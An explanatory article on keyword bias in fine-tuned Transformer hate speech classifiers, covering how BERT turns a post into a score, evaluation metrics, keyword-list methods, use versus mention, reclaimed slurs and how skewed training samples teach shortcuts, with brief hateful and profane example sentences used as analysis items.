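# Keyword bias in Transformer hate speech classifiers

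## How a fine-tuned Transformer labels a post as hate speech

A hate speech classifier scores how likely a post is to be hateful. Platforms and publishers use these scores to select comments for removal or human review, and researchers use them to count hate speech in collections too large to read. Many of the classifiers in current research are Transformers, a type of neural network that engineers first train on general text and then train further, or fine-tune, on posts that people have labelled. Critics say these models have keyword bias, meaning that a slur, a swear word or the mere name of a group raises the score even when the post attacks nobody. If they are right, a platform may remove a woman's comment because she mentions that she is Muslim. Judging whether they are right requires a definition of hate speech and some knowledge of how the model turns text into a score.

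### Hate speech and offensive language

Hate speech can be defined as an attack on people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads uses a similar definition and specifies that the attack must be on people "rather than concepts or institutions". The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* uses a broader definition that covers pejorative and discriminatory language about people "on the basis of who they are", but it also excludes remarks about states and tenets of faith. Under these definitions, comparing Muslims to vermin is hate speech, but calling Islam a false religion generally is not. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, and datasets differ on borderline cases.

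A post that contains a slur is not necessarily hate speech under such a definition. Meta allows users to quote slurs to condemn or report them, or to apply slurs to themselves, as long as the intention is clear. A call to bar a religious group from public office is also an attack, even if every word is polite.

Offensive language is a broader category than hate speech. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) had at least three people label each tweet in a sample as hateful, merely offensive, or neither. Every tweet contained a term from a crowd-sourced hate speech lexicon. Of 24,802 tweets, the majority of coders labeled 5% hateful and 76% offensive, so a rule that flagged every tweet with a listed term as hateful would have been wrong about 95% of the time. "Toxicity", the category behind several widely used tools,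 is broader still and covers rude or unreasonable comments whether or not they concern a group.

### From the sentence to the score

The example sentence "As a Muslim woman, I agree" names a religion and a sex but attacks no one. The model in this example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). Many hate speech classifiers still use it as their starting point.

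The software first cuts the text into tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. Common words have their own entries, and the software splits rarer words and odd spellings into fragments. The sentence yields seven tokens, counting the comma. The software then adds a classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator at the end, for a total of nine.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of BERT's two sizes. This vector, called an embedding, is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one that shows whether it belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair. At this stage, the token vector for "Muslim" is the same in a greeting as in a threat. Only the layers that follow can add information about context.

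Those layers work by self-attention, the mechanism that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of the Transformer. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a matching score for the pair. The model divides the score by √d, where d is the length of the key (64 here, so it divides by 8), because very large scores would leave training with almost no signal to learn from. The softmax function then exponentiates a token's scores and divides each by their total, so that they become positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is:

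softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the query of the classification token scores 3 against "Muslim", 1 against "woman", 1 against "agree" and 0 against each of the other six tokens. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 2.7, 2.7 and six times 1, which add up to 31.5. Dividing each by the total gives "Muslim" a weight of 0.64, "woman" and "agree" 0.09 each, and the other tokens 0.03 each. "Muslim" therefore supplies nearly two thirds of what this step passes to the classification token. It may still not matter to the verdict, because the value it passes on may contain nothing that the later steps use.

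BERT runs twelve such operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Each head has its own matrices, so one may draw mostly on the neighbouring word while another draws on a name at the far end of the sentence. The layer joins the twelve results, projects them back to 768 numbers and adds these to the token's previous vector. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. BERT has twelve layers, so it has 144 heads in total. Its attention runs in both directions, so the vector at "Muslim" can include information from the "I agree" that comes after it. By the middle layers, that vector mixes information from the whole sentence, which is one of several reasons to be cautious about treating attention weights as explanations.

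The label depends on the vector at the classification token after the last layer, which Devlin and colleagues call C. An output layer multiplies C by a matrix W, which has one row for each label, and a softmax turns the two resulting scores into probabilities. If the sentence scores 1.2 for "hateful" and 0.4 for "not hateful", the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. This design remains standard. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) put the same kind of linear layer on the same token in all four BERT-type models they tested.

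### What training adjusts

BERT is trained in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in text from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), and trained the network to predict them from the words on either side. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither task involves judging whether text is hateful, but the first teaches the network a lot about which words tend to occur together. Devlin and colleagues point out that the vector C is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

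Fine-tuning trains the model on labeled posts. For two classes, the output layer adds 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million, and training adjusts all of them, including the attention matrices and embeddings. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In the example above, the annotators labeled the post "not hateful" and the model gave that label a probability of 0.31, so the loss is 1.17. If the probability had been 0.95, the loss would have been 0.05. After each batch of posts, the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Girón and colleagues used batches of 32 posts and went through the training set at most five times.

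The loss depends only on the posts and their labels, not on the definition of hate speech that the annotators may have been given. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a conventional moderation classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common. Learning to identify who is attacking whom will lower the loss, but so will relying on a word that is common in posts labeled hateful, as long as that word keeps predicting the label.

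### Two kinds of error, and scores that hide them

A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a hateful post that it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Precision (P) is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall (R) is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P+R), which is high only when both are high. Researchers often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of each class's F1 score.

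A high overall F1 can hide poor performance on hate speech. Davidson and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a pre-Transformer model, on their tweets. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but its F1 for the hate class was about 0.51, with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61. More than half of the tweets it labeled hateful were not, and it missed nearly four in ten hateful tweets. Because hateful tweets were rare, these errors had little effect on the overall F1.

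AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. Girón and colleagues prefer it because hate speech datasets are imbalanced and because anyone can reset a threshold with a little new data. Like F1, though, AUC is an average over a test set. A model could misjudge every harmless sentence that names Muslims and still score well if the test set contained few such sentences.

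The choice of test set therefore matters as much as the choice of score. An in-domain test uses posts from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-domain test uses posts from other sources. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab, and tested it on HateXplain and four other datasets. They also gave the same test posts to eight open large language models (LLMs), which they instructed to answer yes or no but did not train on hate speech labels. The right-hand column shows the best result among the eight for each dataset, which favors the LLMs somewhat.

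| Test set | BERT fine-tuned on HateXplain (AUC) | Best prompted LLM (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (in-domain) | 0.866 | 0.662 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments) | 0.666 | 0.696 |
| Stormfront (white supremacist forum) | 0.777 | 0.815 |
| ETHOS (short social media texts) | 0.711 | 0.853 |
| HateCheck (sentences written as tests) | 0.600 | 0.877 |

BERT easily wins on the dataset it was trained on but loses on all the others. Its average score on the four datasets it wasn't trained on is 0.688, and on HateCheck it is not far above guessing. HateCheck's sentences include negated hate and replies that quote hate to reject it. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) found the same weakness with a different measure in *To Jev or Not?*. Their two trained classifiers, a fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and a model based on counts of words and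 letter sequences, lost up to 54 points when tested on other datasets.

A model that had learned the vocabulary of one collection would probably show drops of this size, but the drops do not prove that this is the cause. As Paschalides and colleagues note, a new dataset differs in language, sampling and annotation habits all at once, and some of the "errors" may be posts that the two sets of annotators would have labelled differently.

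### Where these classifiers work today

LLMs can now label hate speech from written instructions, without labelled data, and fine-tuned classifiers are used alongside them. For years the best-known classifier was Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and ran in the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media. Of the research papers reviewed there, 50 used Perspective to measure online discourse, 29 to filter LLM training text, and 61 to evaluate LLM output. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end on 31 December 2026 and cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions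 and inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

Cost is the main reason to keep a small model. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, found that fine-tuned BERT-type models matched and often beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The tests used film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia categories, whose labels are far less open to dispute than those for hate speech. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-reading model. It also combines the two in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small classifiers select content for a slower reasoning model to review. The reasoning model can correct the classifiers' false positives but not their false negatives, because it never receives them.

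Fine-tuning is still useful despite the newest LLMs, at least by the usual measure. When Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol each dataset's definition of hate speech, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.976 on HateCheck but only 0.682 on Measuring Hate Speech. The argument that fine-tuned models are cheaper is weakening, however. Jev, a hosted model that chooses from a fixed list of answers using a written definition, came within 1.6 points of the best commercial LLM on HateCheck at about 97% lower cost.

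When a fine-tuned model processes "As a Muslim woman, I agree", the classification vector in the last layer may reflect that the speaker is describing herself and attacks nobody. It may equally reflect little more than the presence of the word "Muslim", if that was enough to predict the labels in training. The concern that a model relies on such words has a precedent in Jigsaw's own tests, published in 2018, where "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues recall.

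## What a hate-associated keyword is, and when it is decisive

A keyword, or hate-associated token, is a word that is much more frequent in posts labeled hateful than in other posts. Keywords can be slurs, swear words, hashtags or religious terms, such as "Muslim" in "As a Muslim woman, I agree", and any of them may mislead a classifier. Because the definition is purely statistical, a keyword need not be hostile, and it may have no bearing on whether a particular post is hate speech. A word that does settle that question is decisive. Frequency counts can't identify decisive words, because that requires a judgment about meaning.

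### Four kinds of keyword

Girón and colleagues argue that hate speech requires both a protected target and hostility or contempt towards that target. Slurs, profanity, identity terms and topic words relate to these conditions differently, so a classifier's mistakes depend on which kind of word it relies on.

A slur seems to meet both conditions for hate speech by itself, because it picks out a group and insults it. It is evidence of hate speech, but a classifier goes wrong when it treats the slur as conclusive and ignores who is speaking or whether they are quoting someone else.

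Profanity meets neither condition. People swear when a bus is late or when they are with friends, and *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) cites research in which swearing often strengthened social bonds. A classifier that relies on swear words has learned to detect offensive language instead of hate speech.

An identity term such as "Muslim" or "gay" names a possible target but expresses no hostility. A classifier that relies on such terms harms the people a hate speech policy should protect, since they use these words to describe themselves. But it can't ignore the terms, because it has to determine whether a post targets a group.

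Topic words, such as "border" or a campaign hashtag, become keywords because of how researchers gathered the posts or what was in the news that month. A classifier that relies on them fails as soon as the topic changes. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on 104 languages, to detect hate speech against immigrants. The model trained on English tweets reached a macro-F1 of only 0.368 on English test tweets, while models trained on Italian or Spanish reached 0.635 and 0.596 on the same tweets. Nozza traced the failure to hashtags such as #SendThemBack, which the dataset's creators had used to collect the English tweets. Removing the hashtags from the training data raised the score to 0.438, so they explain only part of the gap. #SendThemBack is also not quite neutral, since it is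 close to a call for exclusion.

### How researchers compile keyword lists

The simplest method is to write the list by hand. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta et al., 2026) describes a competition in which teams built systems to detect reclaimed slurs, meaning slurs that members of the insulted group use positively. The organizers started with the homosexuality-related entries in HurtLex, a multilingual lexicon of hateful words, and added to them after discussing the list as a team and consulting the LGBTQ+ community. Meta keeps separate slur lists for different markets. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has asked the company to publish how it chooses the words and assigns them to countries. In a Kenyan case, the Board said Meta should have considered that a word on the list had several colloquial meanings and that its ethnic overtones were not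 fixed.

Other methods derive the list from labeled posts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, hateful) = log₂ [ P(word, hateful) / (P(word) × P(hateful)) ]

This is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the share of hateful posts among those with the word and the share of hateful posts overall. A PMI of 0 means no association, and each additional point means the ratio doubles. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and "Muslim" occurs in 60 hateful posts and 140 others. Then 30% of the posts with "Muslim" are hateful, compared with 10% overall, and the PMI is log₂ 3, or 1.58.

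Class-weighted frequency instead gives a high score to words that are common in hateful posts, and a lower score if they are also common in other posts. One version multiplies the number of hateful posts containing the word by ln(M/(m + 1)), where M is the number of other posts and m is how many of them contain the word. The table shows both scores for invented counts.

| Word | Hateful posts with it | Other posts with it | PMI | Weighted frequency |
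|---|---|---|---|---|
| [slur] | 100 | 25 | 3.00 | 585 |
| fucking | 200 | 300 | 2.00 | 680 |
| Muslim | 60 | 140 | 1.58 | 249 |
| border | 40 | 160 | 1.00 | 161 |
| today | 50 | 450 | 0.00 | 150 |
| a one-off misspelling | 1 | 0 | 3.32 | 9 |

PMI ranks the misspelling first based on a single post, which is why researchers usually set a minimum count. Weighted frequency ranks the swear word first and "today", which has no association with hate, almost level with "border". Neither score would change if all 60 hateful posts containing "Muslim" attacked some other group.

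A method from 2021 scores pairs of words by the attention weights between them. It fine-tunes BERT to separate offensive tweets from others, then runs every tweet through the model again. For each pair of words in a tweet, it adds up the attention weights from the twelve heads of the last layer, leaving out function words, word fragments and special tokens. It multiplies this sum by 0.1, then adds the result to the pair's running total if the tweet is offensive or subtracts it if the tweet is not. A pair with a sum of 2.0 in an offensive tweet and 1.5 in an inoffensive one therefore ends with a total of 0.05.

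Pairs with a positive total become the edges of a graph in which the words are nodes. The words are then ranked by eigenvector centrality:

c(i) = (1/λ) Σⱼ a(i, j) c(j)

Here c(i) is the score of word i, a(i, j) is the total for words i and j, and λ is a constant (the eigenvalue). A word scores high if it has strong links to other words that score high. The highest-scoring nouns, adjectives and verbs form the list.

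This method takes each word's neighbors into account, but its results still depend on the labels and on how the tweets were collected. On the tweets of OffensEval 2019, a competition on offensive language, it listed "stupid" but also "liberals", which the organizers had used as a search term. Lists also transfer poorly between datasets. Adding a list extracted from a 2020 dataset to a small neural classifier raised its F1 on that dataset from 0.796 to 0.807, while adding the 2019 list lowered it considerably.

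### Necessary and sufficient words

A word is decisive in a post if removing or replacing it would change the post's correct label. The correct label is the one that a stated definition of hate speech gives, whatever a model outputs. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) expresses this kind of counterfactual as two probabilities. Let X be the word at some position in the text, x a particular word, c the rest of the text, and y the label. Y(X = x) is the label the text would have with x in that position, and Y(X ≠ x) is the label it would have with a different word there.

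Probability of necessity = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, c, Y = y )

Probability of sufficiency = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, c, Y ≠ y )

A word's necessity is the probability that a text with both the word and the label would lose the label if another word replaced that word. Its sufficiency is the probability that inserting the word into a text with neither would produce the label. Suppose that ten other words fit in place of "Muslims" in "Muslims are vermin". Nine of them, such as "pigeons", make the sentence harmless, but "Jews" leaves it hateful, so the necessity of "Muslims" here is 0.9. Its sufficiency is low, because inserting "Muslims" into a harmless sentence such as "Pigeons are welcome here" does not make the sentence hateful. In practice, a language model can generate the replacements and people can label the results.

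To test whether a keyword is decisive, the replacement should fit the sentence but lack the property in question, such as insulting a group. If slurs were replaced only with other slurs, a slur would hardly ever count as necessary. When a post contains two slurs for the same group, the test should replace both together, since replacing either one alone leaves the post hateful.

Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient to determine the label, and admit that almost every word is spurious by this standard. They therefore separate irrelevant features from necessary ones. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, so a model should give the same answer whatever the name. The word "not" can't determine the label alone either, but it is necessary because nobody could label the sentence correctly without it.

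The same distinction is useful for hate speech. Swear words and topic words are mostly irrelevant. Identity terms are often necessary to an attack but far from sufficient. The identity term should therefore affect a classifier's output for "Muslims are vermin" but not for "As a Muslim woman, I agree".

This also affects how researchers should test for keyword bias. They can replace an irrelevant word and check that the output stays the same, but they have to keep a necessary word and change its context, which may introduce other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues found an example of such difficulties in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. When the sentences shared most of their words but the second did not follow from the first, RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, was right on 93.6% of ordinary pairs but only 56.2% of pairs written to expose reliance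 on shared words. The written pairs also used harder grammar, so reliance on shared words may not explain the whole drop. The same caution applies to hand-written tests for hate speech, such as HateCheck.

### Six posts

The following invented posts show what the counterfactual test gives in practice.

| Case | Post | Replacement | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | "Muslims are vermin" | "Muslims" → "Wasps" | Changes to not hateful |
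| Condemnation | "He called my son a [slur] and nobody stopped him" | [slur] → "liar" | Stays not hateful |
| Reclaimed slur | "Proud [slur], ten years out today" | [slur] → "lesbian" | Stays not hateful if the writer belongs to the group |
| Negation | "I don't hate Muslims" | "don't" → nothing | Changes to hateful |
| Emphasis | "This bus is so fucking late" | "fucking" → "very" | Stays not hateful |
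| No keyword | "People who pray like that shouldn't live on our street" | "pray" → "park" | Changes to not hateful |

In the direct attack, "vermin" is decisive too, because "Muslims are neighbors" is harmless. Neither "Muslims" nor "vermin" is enough on its own to make the post hateful. In the negated sentence, the two words most likely to be on a keyword list are "hate" and "Muslims", but "don't" keeps the post harmless. Any list built from word counts would probably miss the last post, because "pray" appears in so many harmless posts. Here "pray" is decisive because it turns a complaint about a street into a complaint about a religion.

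We can't tell whether the reclaimed slur is hateful without knowing who wrote it, because an outsider could post the same words in mockery. Most people can easily judge the condemnation and the swearing, but classifiers have often misclassified both.

### Taboo words as exclamations

Italians may say "porca puttana" (literally "pig whore") when a washing machine breaks, and Spanish speakers use "puta" in a similar way. Although the words literally insult women, these exclamations target nobody. Nozza tested what happens when a classifier has not learned this by training one version of multilingual BERT on labeled tweets about women in other languages only, and another on such tweets in the test language.

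Taboo expressions of this type occurred in 294 of the 1,000 Italian test tweets. The model without Italian training labeled 9 of them correctly, and the model trained on Italian labeled 291 correctly. All 276 tweets with "porca puttana" were harmless, and the model without Italian training mislabeled every one. In Spanish, 627 of 799 test tweets contained such an expression. The model without Spanish training labeled 365 of them correctly, and the model trained on Spanish labeled 514 correctly. Adding only 1% of the Italian training set, or 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish data raised macro-F1 on Italian from 0.440 to 0.660.

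The Italian model could have achieved its near-perfect result by treating "porca puttana" as a sign of harmlessness, since the phrase never occurred in a misogynous test tweet. In the example that Nozza examined, the phrase did push the model's output strongly towards "not misogynous". The model might therefore miss a tweet that attacks a woman and contains the phrase.

XLM-R, a stronger multilingual model, did not remove the problem. It scored 0.806 on Italian when trained on Italian, but 0.604 when trained on English and 0.511 when trained on Spanish. These results date from 2021, but teams still chose XLM-R most often in MultiPRIDE's text-only task in 2026.

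A change of dialect can have the same effect as a change of language. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) compared Perspective API's scores with the judgments of people from the groups that the slurs insult. One of the largest disagreements was over a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once. The post used a British word for cigarettes that is also a homophobic slur, and Perspective's identity-attack score was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported the post.

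### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. A parent who reports that someone called their son a slur is mentioning the word. People who quote a hateful claim to rebut it are also mentioning its words, often without quotation marks.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on hateful statements paired with rebuttals written by human experts. One rebuttal traced the claim that Jews are born greedy to medieval stereotypes. The table shows both types of error for four of the systems, with margins of roughly 5 to 10 percentage points.

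| System | Rebuttals flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective API (identity attack) | 21% | 33% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

HateBERT, a variant of BERT, flagged 24% of the rebuttals and 22% of the hateful statements, so it could not tell the two apart on these texts. GPT-4 did better, but its error rate varied by group. It wrongly flagged 12% of rebuttals about Jews and 1% of those about women. Quotation marks did not seem to help. GPT-4 flagged 29% of rebuttals that contained them and 7% of the rest, though very few rebuttals had quotation marks and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

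Some of these errors seem to come from confusing use with mention. When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether a text used or mentioned harmful language, it misclassified 20% of the hate speech rebuttals as use. Across hate speech and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 16% of the rebuttals it had misclassified this way, compared with 5% of the others. A prompt that explained the distinction, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning cut false positives on hate speech from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements that GPT-4 detected fell only from 80% to 78%.

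Newer models handle simple mentions much better. GPT-6 Sol could hardly have scored near-perfectly on HateCheck if it regularly failed on the test's quotations. But in real posts, people can use a slur while pretending only to mention it. Crescenzi and colleagues discuss an Italian tweet that insults LGBTQ+ people and adds, in parentheses, that one is not allowed to say [slur]. A rule that exempted every mention would let this tweet through.

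### The dispute over slurs

People who agree on a definition of hate speech may still disagree on whether a slur is enough to meet it. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* quotes Meta's definition of slurs as "words that inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" against people with a protected characteristic. Meta's policy treats a slur as sufficient by default, since it allows quoted and self-applied slurs only when the context makes the intention clear.

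Under other policies, whether a post is allowed depends on its whole meaning. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared the written rules behind several moderation models. Meta's Llama Guard 3 follows an industry standard under which hateful content "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". A woman who proudly calls herself a [slur] demeans nobody, so a faithful reading would allow her post. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma lists racial slurs as prohibited but permits positive references to protected groups, so it is unclear whether reclaimed slurs are allowed.

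One argument for a strict default is that slurs can intimidate or upset people who encounter them without signs of a harmless purpose, as the Oversight Board accepted in a 2022 decision on reclaimed Arabic words. Another is that moderators often can't tell who wrote a post. But the default burdens the groups that have reclaimed the words. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* describes five posts that the company removed and later reinstated as errors, after the Board raised them. One was a video about a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur. Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) reports the same sequence for a drag performer's description of themselves. These cases show that a policy with exceptions can still fail in practice, but they don't show how often it does.

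Chance and Chang tested eight AI systems for this failure on 300 English posts, each containing one of three slurs. People from the relevant communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed. Agreement between the systems and the majority judgment ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Llama Guard 3 put reclaimed and derogatory posts in largely the same hazard categories, although its written standard separates them. When they added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed slurs are allowed, its F1 for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its scores fell for derogatory posts too, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed posts. Most of the gain came from ShieldGemma becoming more lenient overall. The eight systems date from around 2024, and stronger models may do better.

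The human judgments are uncertain too. In *IYKYK*, the source of these 300 posts, 21 annotators from the three communities often disagreed about whether a slur was derogatory. Their agreement on this question was between 0.19 and 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if its author did not. For posts with the slur against Black people, Perspective's score differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by 0.42 on average if the author was Black, and by 0.14 if not. Its scores were therefore closer to the judgments that assumed an outsider was speaking. That assumption may be a defensible default for an anonymous post, but it is wrong for many of the people who use the word.

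If the author's identity matters this much, information about the author should help a classifier. MultiPRIDE tested this with 4,983 posts in three languages and supplied short author biographies for the Italian and Spanish posts.

| Language | Reclaimed posts | Annotator agreement (alpha) | Best macro-F1, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 346 of 1,811 | 0.60 | 0.898 |
| Spanish | 221 of 1,461 | 0.30 | 0.778 |
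| English | 147 of 1,711 | 0.16 | 0.642 |

The systems did best where the annotators agreed most. The biographies barely helped. More than half of the systems that competed both with and without them did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a separate model to estimate whether an author was part of the LGBTQ+ community or sympathetic to it. Combining it with a standard classifier gave a macro-F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the classifier alone, but neither difference was statistically significant. These results don't show that identity is irrelevant, because many biographies contained only generic text such as "Music lover".

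In Italian, the wording of a post was also a strong clue to whether a term was reclaimed. Ferrando and colleagues found that the masculine form of one slur was reclaimed in 43 posts and not in 105, while its feminine form was reclaimed in 12 and not in 3. Spellings of the same slur with two letters swapped occurred only in reclaimed posts. The identity term "trans" was reclaimed in 5 posts and not in 451. The organizers had also favored posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", and they warn that systems may have learned these surface cues instead of the author's intent. Crescenzi and colleagues' results support this warning. Their logistic regression on counts of words and letter sequences, which has no representation of who is speaking, came second on the Italian text-only task with 0.896, 0.002 behind the winner.

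## How training data teach a model to rely on keywords

The MultiPRIDE organizers' worry about words like "pride" and "rainbow" applies to most hate speech datasets. Researchers rarely label a random sample of posts, and the way they choose posts can make a word much more strongly associated with the "hateful" label than it is in ordinary use. A model that fits such data well may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails on data that differ from it.

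### Why researchers search for hateful posts

Hate speech is rare. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful, but in Kenya only 31 of 20,000 were. At the average rate, finding 1,000 hateful tweets would require labeling about 143,000 random tweets.

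Most teams therefore search for hateful posts instead of relying on random samples alone. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared six frequently cited datasets and found that none was a purely random sample. Three combined a random sample with posts more likely to be abusive, such as comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The other three started from search terms or topics that attract abuse.

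A keyword search can't find hateful posts that contain none of its keywords. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) measures a dataset's coverage of such posts as the number of hateful posts without a known hate word for every 100 with one. A dataset restricted to posts with known hate words scores 0. A Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues, which mixes keyword search with random sampling, scores 10.4. A model trained on such data sees few examples of hate without keywords, so it makes few training errors if it treats posts without keywords as harmless.

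A search term becomes predictive of the label when the search finds posts that are more hateful than most posts containing that term, or when researchers mix the results with random posts that rarely contain it. Searching for a word is not always enough to make it predictive. Every tweet that Davidson and colleagues collected contained a term from their lexicon, so the presence of a listed term alone could not separate the hateful tweets from the rest. A search term can also be associated with tweets that are not abusive, as Wiegand and colleagues found for "gamergate" in one dataset.

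### From a skewed sample to a learned association

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 posts with a certain identity term, and 600 of them are hateful because the researchers searched where people attack that group. On the platform where the model will work, only 50 of 1,000 posts with the term are hateful. The log-odds of "hateful" given the term are:

In training: ln(600/400) = 0.41

In use: ln(50/950) = −2.94

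Gradient descent moves the model's probability for posts with this term towards 0.60. Suppose the model initially gives every post a probability of 0.10. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a post's log-odds is p − y, where p is the model's probability and y is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one. Each of the 600 hateful posts contributes −0.9 and each of the 400 harmless posts contributes 0.1, for a total of −500. Because the total is negative, raising the log-odds of posts with this term lowers the loss. The total reaches zero only when p is 0.60, where 600 × (−0.4) and 400 × 0.6 cancel out. By then, the average loss on these posts has fallen from 1.42 to 0.67 without the model using any other word.

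To reduce the loss further, the model has to use context to distinguish the 400 harmless posts from the 600 hateful ones. Context is harder to learn from than the term, because the term appears in all 1,000 posts, whereas each of the many ways people express contempt may appear in only a few. In a Transformer, which has no single weight for a word, the same derivative adjusts the word's embedding and the layers above it. How much context the model learns to use depends partly on how many harmless posts contain the term. Ignoring context adds a lot to the loss when there are 400 such posts, but would add almost nothing if there were ten.

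If the model kept the value of 0.41 and used nothing else, it would give all 1,000 posts on the platform a probability of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag every post, and 950 of those flags would be wrong.

A model that also uses context makes fewer mistakes, but the term still affects its predictions. Suppose that, among posts with the term, wording like "As a Muslim woman, I agree" is 1.2 times as common in harmless posts as in hateful ones. That wording lowers the log-odds that the post is hateful by ln 1.2, or 0.18. Starting from 0.41, the model gives the sentence a probability of 0.56 and flags it, whereas starting from −2.94 it would give 0.04. Subtracting 3.35 from the log-odds of every post with the term would correct the error if only the share of hateful posts had changed. In practice, people on the new platform probably also write differently, and the true share may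 be unknown.

### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

The invented figure of 60% is close to an estimate from real data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) examined the training data for an early Jigsaw classifier, which consisted of 127,820 Wikipedia talk-page comments that people had rated as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the same rate held in the training data, roughly 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic. The same calculation gives 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "Muslim" and 9% for "atheist".

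The dataset's creators took a random sample and added comments by blocked users, so keyword searches can't explain these differences. Apparently, many people who wrote "gay" on these pages used it in insults. Random sampling therefore doesn't remove the association between the word and abuse if abusive users favor the word, but it keeps that association closer to what the platform's users write.

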